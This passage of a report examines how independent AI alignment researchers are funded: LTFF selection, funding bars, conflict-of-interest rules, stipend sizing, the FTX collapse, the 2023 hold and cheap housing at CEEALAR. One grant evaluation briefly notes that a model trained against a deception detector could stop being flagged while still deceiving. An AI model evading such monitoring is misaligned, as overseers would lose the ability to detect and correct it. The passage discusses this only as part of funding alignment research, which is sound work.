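Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The December 2021 report gives its total as both $2,123,577 and $2,081,577. In the April 2023 report, the amount for Solomon Sia's work on prediction markets is $71,000 in the write-up but $138,000 in the table. The same report's heading gives 327 as the number of grantees, while the text gives it as the number of grants. It must be the number of grants, since several people appear more than once.

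Adding up different funders' lists would count some people more than once. Joseph Bloom, for example, received $50,000 from the LTFF in February 2023 and $25,000 from two Manifund regrantors that July. Other payments don't appear on a public list of the fund's own spending. The LTFF referred some applicants to private donors, and Open Philanthropy gave small grants directly to people. Andrei Alexandru, for example, used an Open Philanthropy grant to teach himself AI before the LTFF paid for his master's degree.

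### How many people in all

The two LTFF tables list 98 different people, including those whose grants have no stated length. The 2019 and 2021 reports add about ten more, including Collman, Adam Shimi and the three self-directed researchers from April 2019. So the fund awarded research money to roughly 110 named people, not counting anonymous grantees, degree students or those it paid only to study.

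An upper estimate needs more guesswork. By the same looser rule, 134 of about 390 itemized grants from 2022 to April 2024 were for individual alignment research, or about one in three. If that share held for all of the LTFF's 820 grants, about 280 would have gone to such research. The number of people would be lower because some received repeat grants, though grants to teams would offset this a little. The share was certainly lower at the start. In April 2019, only three of the 21 grants went to self-directed alignment researchers. The share may have been higher after April 2024.

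A reasonable estimate is that the LTFF alone has funded 110 to 280 people, or perhaps a third more if those it paid only to study are included. For all funders together, only the minimum of 110 is defensible, because Manifund's 201 projects include an unknown number of individuals, some of whom the LTFF had already paid, and private donors' gifts mostly become known only when a fund mentions them.

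## How funders choose whom to support

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has described its selection process in detail, from an application's arrival to the grant. Until 2021, it ran three rounds a year, with about 50 applications in each. Asya Bergal became chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time, as she recounts in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Bergal and colleagues report that applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023.

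The fund had few people to read applications. Its managers generally spent 3 to 10 hours a week on it on top of their main jobs, and in 2023 EA Funds had only one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh.

### An application's path through the LTFF

The managers rejected some applications without a full evaluation, which funders call a desk rejection. Their published acceptance rates with and without these cases imply that they desk-rejected about a quarter of applications between January 2022 and April 2023.

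The chair assigned each remaining application to a fund manager, called the principal investigator, who weighed the project's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost. Investigators often relied on references or consulted someone who knew the subject. For one biosecurity application, Linchuan Zhang asked an academic in the field for a frank opinion, then checked the academic's reasoning with a researcher outside academia.

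Members of the same team also run the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* lists what they look for. They prefer applicants who can explain concretely how their work would reduce the risks from AI and who have already done good work in a related area, though they accept newcomers who show promise in other ways. They practise hits-based giving, which means accepting that many grants will fail in the hope that a few large successes will outweigh the failures. They sometimes fund a project partly to find out whether that kind of project works. They try to screen out work that could speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe.

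At the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager investigating an application scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above its funding bar. Zhang and Parikh told donors in a post on behalf of the fund in August 2023 that the bar was 2.9. An application with scores of 4, 3 and 1, which average about 2.7, would have failed that month but passed in the spring, when the bar was 2.5.

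Bergal wrote that usually only one manager looked at an application before she gave it a second look, so few applications can have had three scores by 2023. She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

If managers disagreed, they voted. One investigator strongly supported a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for people new to AI safety. Two other managers studied the application and weren't convinced it met the bar, but the grant passed the vote. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund leaned toward approving a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. They thought one person's enthusiasm was a better guide to the rare large successes than everyone's mild approval.

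The investigator also reviewed the applicant's budget and could change the amount, which the chair and Parikh then checked. Legal checks followed, and the applicant signed the paperwork.

### Acceptance rates and the funding bar

| Period | Accepted, counting all applications | Accepted, leaving out desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16% (34 of 211) | – |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 37.4% | 50.0% |
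| May 2023 to March 2024 | 19.3% (159 of 825) | 23.7% (159 of 672) |

An applicant was roughly twice as likely to be funded in 2022 and early 2023 as in the year that followed. The managers desk-rejected a smaller share of applications in the later period (about 19 percent, down from 25), so the whole decline came from applications they evaluated in full.

The 37.4 percent figure may be a little high. Bergal also reported that the fund received 878 applications between March 2022 and March 2023 and funded 263, or 30 percent. The periods differ slightly, but the gap is probably mainly because the 878 include applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn.

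Much of the later decline came from increases in the funding bar. The bar was 2.0 until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes. With more applicants to the LTFF and less money in the field, the managers raised the bar to 2.5, so a researcher whose application averaged 2.2 would have gotten a stipend in October 2022 but not in December. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the higher bar would have excluded 28 percent of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, if their ratings were consistent over time. They raised the bar again when the fund itself ran short of cash, and it peaked around September 2023. Donations then recovered, and by the time of the report on the period to March 2024, the bar was back to about its early 2023 level.

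Independent research stipends seem to have been especially vulnerable to these changes, because many were close to the funding bar. Zhang described a typical borderline applicant as someone above average but not exceptional, at or just out of a leading university, who wanted to do independent research. A mentor might be excited about the project while the fund's managers and advisers were not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind was just good enough to fund before November 2022 and slightly too weak afterwards.

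Zhang and Parikh also combined real applications into fictional ones to show donors what the fund would support at different budgets. With only $100,000 for six months, the fund would pay $55,000 to a highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD, living somewhere cheap, to spend a year looking for new ways advanced models fail. It would need about $7.5 million before it paid $85,000 to another computer science PhD who wanted to move into the theory of agents and whose earlier study grant had produced little.

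In late 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund told donors about some of the most promising applications it had recently turned down. One came from someone who had worked as a machine learning engineer and wanted $25,000 to continue research on a language model that plays chess. A later post, *The Grant Decision Boundary*, described some of the fund's closest decisions, including one about a six-month stipend for independent research on detecting deception.

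These rates also cover organizations, students and projects in other fields, so none of them shows an alignment researcher's own chances. The scores are also rough, since Zhang and Parikh said that managers mainly tried to judge whether an application would reach the bar, and did not score it precisely if it was clearly above or below.

### What persuaded the evaluators

Bergal and colleagues' report explains several individual grant decisions. In three of them, the evaluator had doubts about the research or could not assess it, and recommended the grant anyway.

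Oliver Habryka supported a year's stipend for Alexander Turner, though he mostly disagreed with Turner's research directions. Turner had earlier tried to prove mathematically when AI systems would seek power. He now wanted to study the internal workings of systems trained by reinforcement learning and to work on shard theory, which holds that training gives an AI system many drives that become active in different situations. Habryka was not excited about shard theory or the work on power. He regretted the academic style of the power-seeking results, which he thought had led people to read too much into them. Yet he thought the fund's grants to Turner were probably among its best in recent years.

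Habryka's reason was that Turner did high-quality work within the directions he chose, and that this work had produced more insight than Habryka expected. Habryka argued that when someone's results show that a funder was partly wrong to dismiss a research direction, rewarding them is more important than paying for work whose value the funder is already sure of. He also liked the recent work by Turner's team on steering vectors, which change a model's behavior by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity.

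This is a sensible way for a funder to correct for its own biases, but it only helps people who already have results. By Habryka's count, the fund had supported Turner or his team four times before. A first-time applicant with the same unfashionable idea would have had no results to surprise Habryka with.

Vanessa Kosoy's case was harder because Habryka could not judge her research. She works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, which he had engaged with relatively little and found very dense, and he hadn't found anyone who could explain it to him clearly. He relied on positive references and on her comments in other online discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of alignment. He guessed that her work would expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but added that he was deferring to other people so much that he did not trust his own specific predictions.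 MIRI was paying the other half of Kosoy's stipend, which was further evidence that informed people valued her work, though Habryka did not give it as a reason.

Thomas Larsen evaluated a request for $167,480 from Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who had met through the MATS training program. They wanted to spend six months extending work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who searched inside a language model for a pattern representing whether a statement is true. Larsen asked whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely this team was to succeed.

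On the first point, he expected a modest benefit at most. The method might help a company notice that its model was deceiving people. But if the company then trained the model until the detector stopped flagging it, he expected the detector to fail, leaving the underlying problem unsolved. He still thought that evidence of deception could help persuade people to stop building more capable systems in time.

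The team had begun to replicate the original paper, and Larsen thought their ideas for extending it were reasonable but not amazing. The original method found the pattern by using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. One of the team's ideas was to look at two statements at once, which adds further rules, such as that "p and q" can't be more probable than p alone. None of the four had an established research record, though they had published several papers. Strong references from Burns and John Wentworth made Larsen much more excited about the project. Burns was unusually well placed to judge work that built on his own paper, but he was also more likely than most people to think it worth doing.

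Without a clear case for the research itself, the evaluators relied on evidence about the people. That is reasonable under uncertainty, and probably unavoidable with theory. But references count as separate pieces of evidence only if the referees formed their views independently, and in a field this small they often talk to each other. Better technical evaluators would help, but Bergal wrote that the fund had trouble finding managers for technical alignment because the people it wanted preferred to do their own research. Even with better evaluators, some disagreement would remain. When Zhang praised grantees' work on interpreting language models, a senior figure in the field strongly disputed his assessment, and Zhang said he lacked the expertise to settle the question.

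These cases are also all approvals. The LTFF did not publish comparable accounts of named applicants it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how often it turned down people with equally good references.

### When one person decides

A Manifund regrantor decides alone, subject to Manifund's veto, without scores from others or a common funding bar. A regrantor with $100,000 only has to prefer a grant to other uses of the remaining money.

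In its 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors, Manifund says it looks for taste, hustle and "dealflow", meaning a steady supply of people and projects to consider. It prefers regrantors who have at least five hours a month for the work, but it also accepts busier people, especially if they come across good opportunities in their day jobs. Neel Nanda, for instance, gets to know early-career researchers by mentoring them and uses his connections to find grants.

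A mentor who has watched someone work for months knows more about them than an application form and two references can convey. A regrantor can also act on a hunch without having to persuade colleagues. Manifund argues that spreading decisions among many people keeps the field intellectually diverse, and it does not hold being controversial against a candidate.

The evidence that regrantors choose well comes mostly from Manifund itself. It credits Marcus Abramovitch, a former hedge fund manager, with good early grants to Joseph Bloom and to the research organizations Timaeus and Apollo Research, and says it is happy with all its past regrantors except possibly one. It wants people who have chosen well to get more money. But if most of the value comes from a few successes, a regrantor with one early grant to a successful organization may have been lucky, and Manifund's list contains far more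 about successes than failures.

### Reliance on personal networks

A former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, commenting on Bergal's reflections, said they had not returned after a period away because they had become skeptical of moving money "primarily within existing social circles" with little supervision. They wanted the fund to recruit from a wider pool and to hire managers with more time, even if those managers had less expertise.

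The fund's open application form was its best way of reaching people outside its managers' networks. Bergal believed that considering any application at any time had brought in good projects that other funders never saw. Managers also sought advice beyond their own contacts. In at least two cases, Zhang kept asking around until he found a specialist who could assess an academic's proposal. Still, an applicant whose referees the managers didn't know must have had a harder time than one with a letter from Wentworth. Funders don't seem to have published acceptance rates that would show how much harder.

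The fund's departing head defended the use of insiders in *Closing the LTFF*. The fund had aimed to rely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it supported, because he doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep views about the field. EA Funds has instead given the LTFF's successor a full-time team, and is hiring another grantmaker who knows the field well enough to have their own views on it. It plans to publish quarterly reports with examples of what it funded and why, so donors should eventually be able to compare the two approaches.

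Manifund tries to reach more people by recruiting regrantors with different contacts. It acknowledges that its list could use more people from other fields, countries and age groups. The only such person it names is a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety center in Berkeley. The student is younger than most regrantors but already part of the AI safety community. Manifund also proposes recruiting founders it funded early, which would extend its network through people already in it.

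Some people also evaluate grants for several funders. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger have both been LTFF managers and Manifund regrantors, and Manifund would like to add Zhang and Habryka. Some of the same people may therefore assess someone who applies to both.

### Adverse selection

New funders face a problem that economists call adverse selection. Established funders tend to support the strong projects, so those still seeking money include many that better-informed people have already declined. In *Select examples of adverse selection* (2023), Zhang described anonymized cases that looked good until the LTFF investigated. One academic claimed to have a new line of research, but a respected scientist in a neighboring field said it was common. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier research grant from the fund and had not explained why. Perhaps the most common case on Zhang's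 list was a previous grantee with mediocre results. Occasionally, he found credible evidence of something worse, such as plagiarism or faked data.

Some donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would fund it, only more slowly. In several cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

Zhang gave several reasons not to publish rejections. Some of the information is private, the explanations take time to write, and a public rejection can lead other funders to copy a subjective judgment. It could also discourage good people from applying. He warned against assuming that every unfunded project has a hidden flaw, since the LTFF rejected most applications simply because it did not expect the results to justify the cost. In one case, he was still looking into minor concerns about an applicant when another funder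 paid for the project, apparently without the same checks, and none of his worries came true.

A founder of Manifund replied that the list made him somewhat more inclined to check with the LTFF, but he doubted the problem deserved much of Manifund's effort. He compared this kind of grantmaking to investing in early-stage startups, where missing the one great success is worse than funding many failures. Another commenter objected that a bad grant can do harm, whereas an investor can lose only the money invested. The founder answered with an example in which one of 100 projects is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each, and the rest are worth nothing. Funding them all yields +600. A cautious funder who picked ten and avoided every harmful one would need a 60 percent chance of including the big success to match that. He conceded that careful filtering matters much more if two projects are worth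 +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, because funding everything then yields −1,000.

The example leaves out what the grants cost. Funding 100 projects takes about ten times as much money as funding ten, and no regrantor can fund everything. Setting aside the time it takes, screening helps a regrantor with a fixed budget whenever it picks projects better than chance. The founder argues more convincingly that the best projects don't necessarily look good at the start, so a careful filter may remove them. He cited his own company, Manifold, which the startup investor Y Combinator and a funder called EA Bahamas had turned down.

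Asking an earlier funder for its opinion takes little effort and would catch the worst cases. But if every new funder asks the LTFF and follows its advice, applicants no longer get an independent second opinion. Zhang acknowledged that closely coordinated funders may all make the same mistakes, and said he was not sure how to balance the two dangers.

### Conflicts of interest

In a small field, the person best able to judge an applicant is often a friend or former colleague. Habryka (2020), in *Request for Feedback*, published a draft conflict-of-interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). Because many grants were expected to go to people the fund's managers already knew, the draft required managers to withdraw from decisions in very few cases.

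| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the draft required |
|---|---|
| Romantic partner, now or within the past year; close family | Recusal |
| Significant romantic partner more than a year ago; housemate | Public disclosure if the manager took part and the fund made the grant |
| Close friend; collaborator on a significant project | Disclosure, but no recusal |
| Other friend | Neither |

The draft defined a close friend as someone the manager had spent about four hours a month with over the past year, alone or in a small group. A separate draft policy barred managers from deciding on grants to organizations where they worked or had worked in the past 12 months.

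Will Bradshaw, a commenter, thought the conflict-of-interest rules were too lax and wanted managers to withdraw from decisions about close friends and active collaborators. Jonas Vollmer saw little downside to that, because the manager could still supply information while the others voted. Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a given project, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict. In his experience, people who withdrew also stopped arguing for the grant, and a part-time committee lacked the time to learn what they knew. He thought strict rules would therefore block some of the best grants and penalize managers for getting to know promising people. He preferred to disclose the conflict and have the other managers check the grant more carefully.

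Habryka was probably right about the drawbacks of recusal at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where he said a single manager investigated most grants. But a conflict of interest can also do the most damage in that situation, because nobody else knows enough to notice a biased judgment. His alternative to recusal required colleagues with spare time, which became scarcer as applications multiplied.

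It also needed donors who could see the conflicts of interest. Another commenter, Larks, pointed out that the LTFF's donors depended on public disclosure to judge the fund, unlike the few wealthy people whom Open Philanthropy advised. Habryka agreed that the LTFF should remain very open. Bergal later ended the requirement that every grantee appear in public reports, because she thought privacy would attract better applicants. Donors could no longer see who received the grants left out of those reports, or whether a recipient was a friend of a fund manager.

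## How stipends are set and what living on grants is like

In an appendix to the 2023 payout report by Bergal and colleagues, Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, explained how managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) usually decided how much to pay grantees. He was partly defending the fund, because some of its grants looked large by the standards of charities. He wrote that many grantees could easily get jobs in big technology companies or finance, and that some could earn more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies.

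### The 70 percent rule

A manager first estimated what the applicant would earn in industry for similar work in their planned location, then compared about 70 percent of that figure with the amount the applicant had requested. If the two were close, the applicant got the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, taking into account factors such as the applicant's track record. Parikh said managers were more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

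The fund wanted the rule to pay people fairly, so that they could move into this work without a huge sacrifice. It also wanted to save money and discourage "grifters". Oliver Habryka wrote in the same report that a grantee has less supervision than an employee and can probably get away with producing little, so a full industry salary would attract people who wanted to do that. He also liked that applicants could use the rule to work out a reasonable figure for themselves.

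Habryka's second principle brought pay back up. He thought self-employed people should generally earn 20 to 40 percent more than employees, because they cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. For someone who could earn $150,000 in industry, the sums are as follows.

| | Per year | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Industry salary | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| 70 percent of it | $105,000 | $52,500 |
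| With 20 percent added | $126,000 | $63,000 |
| With 30 percent added | $136,500 | $68,250 |
| With 40 percent added | $147,000 | $73,500 |

The highest correction almost cancels the discount on paper, but the researcher would still be worse off than an employee earning $150,000 because the extra money pays for things an employer would have provided. Parikh mentioned the lack of benefits as a reason for the size of the grants, but his procedure had no separate step for it, so it is unclear how many grantees got the correction.

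Alexander Turner's one-year grant of $220,000 is the higher example. Habryka described both principles when he explained the grant, but did not publish the industry salary he started from. If he applied both, that salary was between $224,000 and $262,000. If he applied only the 70 percent rule, it was about $314,000.

Most grantees got far less. The median research stipend in the same report was about $60,000 a year, which is 70 percent of roughly $86,000. Many recipients lived in cheaper places or were too inexperienced to command a high salary. But the procedure probably also held some stipends down, because the managers were reluctant to raise a low request. Applicants who didn't know the going rate could ask for too little and receive much less than they might have.

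The managers adjusted the rule for very high and very low earners. One guest manager told a prospective applicant that someone who could earn $300,000 probably wouldn't get 70 percent of it, while someone who would otherwise earn $50,000 might reasonably get all of it or more. This manager also considered local living costs and whether the applicant had a family. The norm remained 70 percent even after a successful first grant.

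### A six-month grant, month by month

A new researcher who gets, say, $52,500 for six months began working unpaid well before applying. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth advised newcomers to read a lot, settle on a strategy and publish a few posts about it before they applied. He guessed that this would take a few months for someone with his background who already knew they wanted to enter the field. It had taken him about a year.

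When EA Funds opened the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to year-round applications in 2021, it aimed to evaluate most of them within 21 days and all of them within 42. The median response from January 2022 to April 2023 took 29 days, so the fund missed the first target. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, gave a mean of 54 days across all years, but she warned that this figure was very unstable and acknowledged that a small number of applicants had waited a very long time. Approved applicants still had to complete legal checks and paperwork before receiving any money.

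A researcher who wants no break in income has to apply again while the first grant is still running. If a decision takes 54 days, that means applying a little over four months into a six-month grant. The fund managers would then be judging about four months of work, including the time spent finding a good question. About a third of the research stipends in the LTFF's report on May 2023 to March 2024 lasted only four months, which would leave just over two months to produce something before reapplying. This probably hurts people developing a new theory more than people running quick experiments.

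If the second decision comes late, the researcher lives on savings. With two unpaid months, the $52,500 has to cover eight months instead of six, a rate of $78,750 a year, or about half the industry salary. If the fund had added 30 percent, the rate would be about $102,000 a year, slightly below the rate under the plain 70 percent rule with no gap, so the two unpaid months would have used up the whole increase. The LTFF occasionally paid for a gap directly. It gave one anonymous grantee $12,000 for two months of living expenses while they waited to join a US think tank.

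Longer grants would reduce the problem. EA Funds told applicants that it could consider longer commitments and was willing to tell them how hard it expected further funding to be to get. But the LTFF's research stipends for a year or more became rarer after April 2023. One independent researcher complained online that initial funding was easy to find, but nobody had a plan for what came next except a job at a big lab. The researcher wrote that renewing a grant every year for ten years might be possible but would be very stressful. Someone who spent a year studying and a year doing research could also lose the chance to return to their old career. Richard Möhn, whose four-year attempt is the subject of *I'm leaving AI alignment*, had nine months of funding and then had to start applying again.

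### Taxes, insurance, visas and credit

The LTFF expected grantees to work full time but did not provide health insurance, an office or operational support. How much this costs a grantee depends heavily on the country.

In the United States, a stipend is normally taxable income for anyone who isn't studying for a degree. If it also counts as self-employment income, the researcher owes 15.3 percent for Social Security and Medicare, while an employee pays 7.65 percent and the employer pays the rest. On $105,000, the researcher would owe about $6,800 more than an employee on the same pay, though an income tax deduction returns part of it. A fellowship that requires no services may be exempt from this tax. No employer withholds tax from the stipend, so a new grantee who spends the whole payment can end up with a large bill. American grantees also have to buy their own health insurance unless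 a partner's job or a public program covers them.

Health insurance is a smaller worry for researchers in the United Kingdom, because the National Health Service covers residents, but self-employed researchers still get less parental pay than employees. An eligible employee gets 90 percent of her pay for the first six weeks of maternity leave. A self-employed woman can claim Maternity Allowance for up to 39 weeks, but the government caps it at a flat weekly rate from the start. She must also have worked in at least 26 of the 66 weeks before the baby is due, and 26 weeks is about the length of one typical grant. The United States has no national paid leave for either group, and its federal right to 12 weeks of unpaid leave covers only employees.

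Visa rules can prevent a researcher from living on a grant. The main skilled-work visas in the United States and Britain, the H-1B and the Skilled Worker visa, require an employer to sponsor the applicant, and a funder that pays a stipend is not an employer. Britain's Global Talent visa does not require a job, but most applicants need an approved body to endorse them as leaders or potential leaders in their field, and first-time grantees will often have too little work to show. Someone working abroad on a sponsored visa may therefore lose the right to stay if they leave their job for a grant.

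Mortgages are also harder to get. Fannie Mae, which buys a large share of American home loans, generally wants lenders to see a two-year history of self-employment income. A researcher on their second six-month grant has at most a year of grant income to show.

### The collapse of FTX

The Future Fund, financed by FTX's founder, opened in February 2022 and quickly became a major funder of AI safety and other causes, with some grants going to individuals. At the time, many people in the field thought money would stay plentiful. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that it would probably be unable to honor many of its promised grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. People who had left jobs or turned down offers because of a promised grant were left without income.

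After FTX went bankrupt, Future Fund grantees who had already been paid had to worry that they might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law lets the managers of a bankrupt company's estate try to recover what the company gave away in the two years before it filed, if the company was insolvent at the time and got no fair value in return. All of the Future Fund's grants fell within those two years. Acting in good faith does not protect a recipient who gave nothing in exchange. A researcher could have argued that completed research counted as value, but would have needed a lawyer to do it. The estate had much less to gain from pursuing a single stipend than a large charity. Effective Ventures, which hosted the LTFF, eventually agreed to repay about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. Even so, a cautious grantee would have left the money unspent, and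 so would have struggled to live on the grant.

The LTFF was the obvious place for these people to turn, but it became slower when they needed it. Bergal wrote that FTX's collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder, while at least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. She thought the fund had become significantly less reliable, especially in the eight months after the collapse, and she apologized to applicants. She also changed the application form to warn people with urgent requests that the fund might miss their deadline and to advise them to apply elsewhere too.

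Habryka began to question the size of the fund's stipends as well. Many good projects could no longer pay people what they had planned. He thought it might be right to cut stipends substantially, even if that meant losing some talent, to be better prepared for the next shock. He was also unsure how growing public concern about AI would affect pay, since it could bring in more donors or more researchers competing for the same grants. He was still undecided when he recommended $220,000 for Turner.

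### The 2023 hold

By the summer of 2023 the LTFF was short of money. Linchuan Zhang, writing as Linch (2023), calculated that it needed $6.2 million for the next six months. It expected about $700,000 from individual donors, which Open Philanthropy's matching would raise to $2.1 million, leaving it $4.1 million short. Many of the waiting applicants had just finished the MATS training program and wanted to continue their research from it. Habryka considered these applications better than usual and highly time-sensitive. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, looked at a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford.

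The managers responded by putting on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had passed the funding bar. A hold can be worse for applicants than a rejection, because it gives them a good reason to keep waiting instead of taking a job, but no date to plan around.

Some applicants may not have known about the hold. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's report (2023), a reader who had just spoken to an applicant asked whether the managers had told the people affected. Another commenter had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without a reply. A fund representative apologized for the delay and for missing the emails. It isn't clear whether this application was on hold or forgotten, and the applicant couldn't tell either.

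The LTFF's silence could also cost applicants money from other donors. AI Safety Support, a small charity that helped people enter the field, ran out of funds while it waited for the LTFF's decision. Its head had been talking to a donor who could have funded it for a whole year, but the donor hesitated, assuming from the delay that the LTFF had concerns about the charity. In fact, the LTFF was low on money and would already have rejected the application if it had been below the normal bar. The charity's head learned this a few days after announcing the closure, and said that better communication would have helped more than faster decisions.

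Other funders offered little help. In a public Q&A that September, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF, 2023) expected that most of its grantees would wait many months if they applied to Open Philanthropy, or would quickly be told that it had no time and that they should try the LTFF. An Open Philanthropy employee, however, thought their team would have taken well under three months with a different small project.

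The shortage was fairly brief. On September 13, Zhang reported that the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with matching, and was no longer severely short of money for the next six months. Bergal had expected to make several of the postponed grants once the fundraising was over. A funder can reasonably regard a delay of a few months as a passing difficulty, but it lasts for most of the period that an applicant for a six-month stipend asked the fund to cover.

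A commenter with long experience of nonprofit fundraising pointed out that conventional funders often take three to six months, so the Long-Term Future Fund was probably quicker than most even when it was slow. That is a fair defense of the fund's managers, but waiting can be harder for independent researchers, who may have neither the reserves that an established charity usually has nor the salary that a professor keeps while an application is pending.

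### Waiting times in 2025 and 2026

The LTFF went back from year-round applications to fixed rounds in early 2025, with a first deadline of February 15, according to *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025). EA Funds was leaving Effective Ventures, so the organizations involved stopped processing new grants in June and July. During those months, the LTFF could pay only people whose grants its managers had recommended by June 1 and who had completed the legal checks by June 10. Managers kept evaluating applications, but anyone who applied after May 9 had to wait until at least August 1 for the legal checks and payment. One person heard on May 31 that the managers had recommended their grant and sent the documents on June 2, but still had to ask publicly whether the money would arrive before August.

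When the pause ended, the LTFF gave registered charities priority over individuals. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* cited operational reasons and asked all other applicants to allow extra time. The same page still advertised grants as "usually granted within 21 days".

EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs applicants to the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff, which should help, since Bergal blamed many of the LTFF's delays on managers fitting the work around other jobs. But EA Funds has warned that responses will be slower at first. It also acknowledged that when decisions are late, applicants may choose a PhD or a secure job because "people need to eat and keep the lights on".

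EA Funds reported that Lightcone Commons expects to hold a round about every three months. The first round allows about three months between the deadline and most payments. On that schedule, a researcher with a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one about halfway through to avoid a gap in funding, or earlier if no deadline fell then. Manifund can pay within a week of a regrantor's recommendation, which is much faster than anything the LTFF offered, but this only helps researchers whom a regrantor has already decided to fund.

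Nobody seems to have published waiting times for 2025 or 2026 that are directly comparable to the 29-day median. The available evidence suggests that waits became shorter for well-connected researchers and longer, at least in 2025, for individuals applying to the LTFF. A critic of the fund's earlier figures noted that an average for recent applications leaves out people who are still waiting. The critic suggested looking at everyone who had applied at least three months earlier and reporting how long the slowest 20 percent and 5 percent waited, along with the share who had heard nothing.

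### Who can take the risk

Under this system, researchers bear most of the risk that a funder is slow or runs out of money. That risk is easier to bear for people who have savings, a partner with a salary, cheap housing, or parents they could move back in with. It also helps to have no children and to be a citizen of the country they want to work in. The system fairly clearly favors people in these circumstances, but nobody can say how strongly, because funders have not published data on their grantees' families or finances.

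Young people can live on short grants more easily, and the field already had plenty of young people. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that effective altruist causes had recruited mainly undergraduates, partly because they would "work for peanuts" and had no existing career to leave. He thought alignment needed more people with a broad technical education, which takes years to acquire, and told postgraduates and adjunct professors that they could probably earn more as independent researchers. That may well have been true of the yearly rate, but many people of that age have a mortgage or a child, and need good pay for longer than six months.

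Some people without grants keep trying to enter the field. In the discussion of *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher*, one person hoping for a study grant expected that, if things went badly, they would be jobless, unfunded and working on "harebrained side-business ideas". A software engineer with a similar background planned to apply to research organizations and the LTFF, then fall back on a PhD, because government money could probably support more people.

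Some researchers take jobs at AI companies instead. A guest manager at the LTFF said in 2023 that they knew people who were interviewing for teams at Anthropic that make AI more capable, because those were the only jobs they could find that were close to safety and offered some job security. The manager guessed that a shortage of LTFF money was sending more researchers there. This is one person's impression from conversations, but if it is right, some of the people the stipends were meant to attract went into work that many of the fund's own managers thought could make the problem worse.

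## Low-cost housing and shared workplaces

A funder who can't afford a full stipend, or doesn't want to risk one on an unproven researcher, can lower the researcher's living costs instead. According to the EA Hotel's account of its origins, people in effective altruism had tried several times by 2017 to change how the community housed itself. Their idea was to move together to somewhere very cheap, so that everyone could cut their costs while keeping most of their contacts. London and the San Francisco Bay Area had the contacts and the money, but high living costs there pushed many people into safe, short-term plans.

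Greg Colbourn bought a 17-bedroom hotel in Blackpool, a seaside resort in northwest England where property is cheap. It opened in 2018 as the EA Hotel, later became a registered charity, and is now called the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). Colbourn originally planned to give people free room and board, plus a small allowance, for up to two years.

### Who gets a room and what comes with it

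Residents with grants now pay between nothing and £900 a month, according to CEEALAR's 2026 entry rules. They get a bedroom, which they may share with one other person, and access to shared workspaces. They help themselves to breakfast and lunch, and take turns cooking a vegan dinner for everyone. Some also get money for other living costs, depending on their finances and how important the staff think their project is.

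The first stay lasts up to six weeks. Residents can then ask for extensions of up to three months at a time, up to a total of 12 months. Most foreign residents come without a visa or on a standard visitor visa, which normally allows six months, so many can't stay the full year in one visit.

CEEALAR does not require credentials, but applicants need a clear idea of how their project would reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). They should also be able to work without much direction and have a reason for needing CEEALAR in particular. The staff usually decide within two weeks, though they may wait until eight weeks before the proposed arrival date to put together a good mix of residents.

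Under an older procedure, CEEALAR held video interviews with promising applicants for stays of more than 30 days. An applicant then passed if a committee expected their work to do at least as much good as donating the cost of their stay to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. The bar rose as the rooms filled up. This test made the committee consider the cost of even a cheap room, but nobody can very precisely compare the value of a few months of self-study with that of cash for a poor family.

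About 20 people live at CEEALAR at a time. By November 2025, it had hosted 66 grantees that year, which implies an average stay of roughly three months.

CEEALAR doesn't seem to have published the share of residents who work on AI safety. Its list of outputs for the year to October 2020 covers 13 residents, five under AI safety and four under other existential risks. One of the five had enrolled in a computing degree. In September 2024 the staff began recruiting mainly for AI safety. *AI Winter Season at EA Hotel* (CEEALAR, 2024) invited people working on governance and outreach as well as researchers, so even if a high share of residents worked on AI safety, many of them would not be doing alignment research.

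### Six months in Blackpool or a $50,000 stipend

The table shows the cost of one resident for six months, calculated from CEEALAR's published costs at its late 2025 exchange rate of about $1.31 to the pound. The first row comes from *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9* (2020) and the second from *How The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research would use additional funding*.

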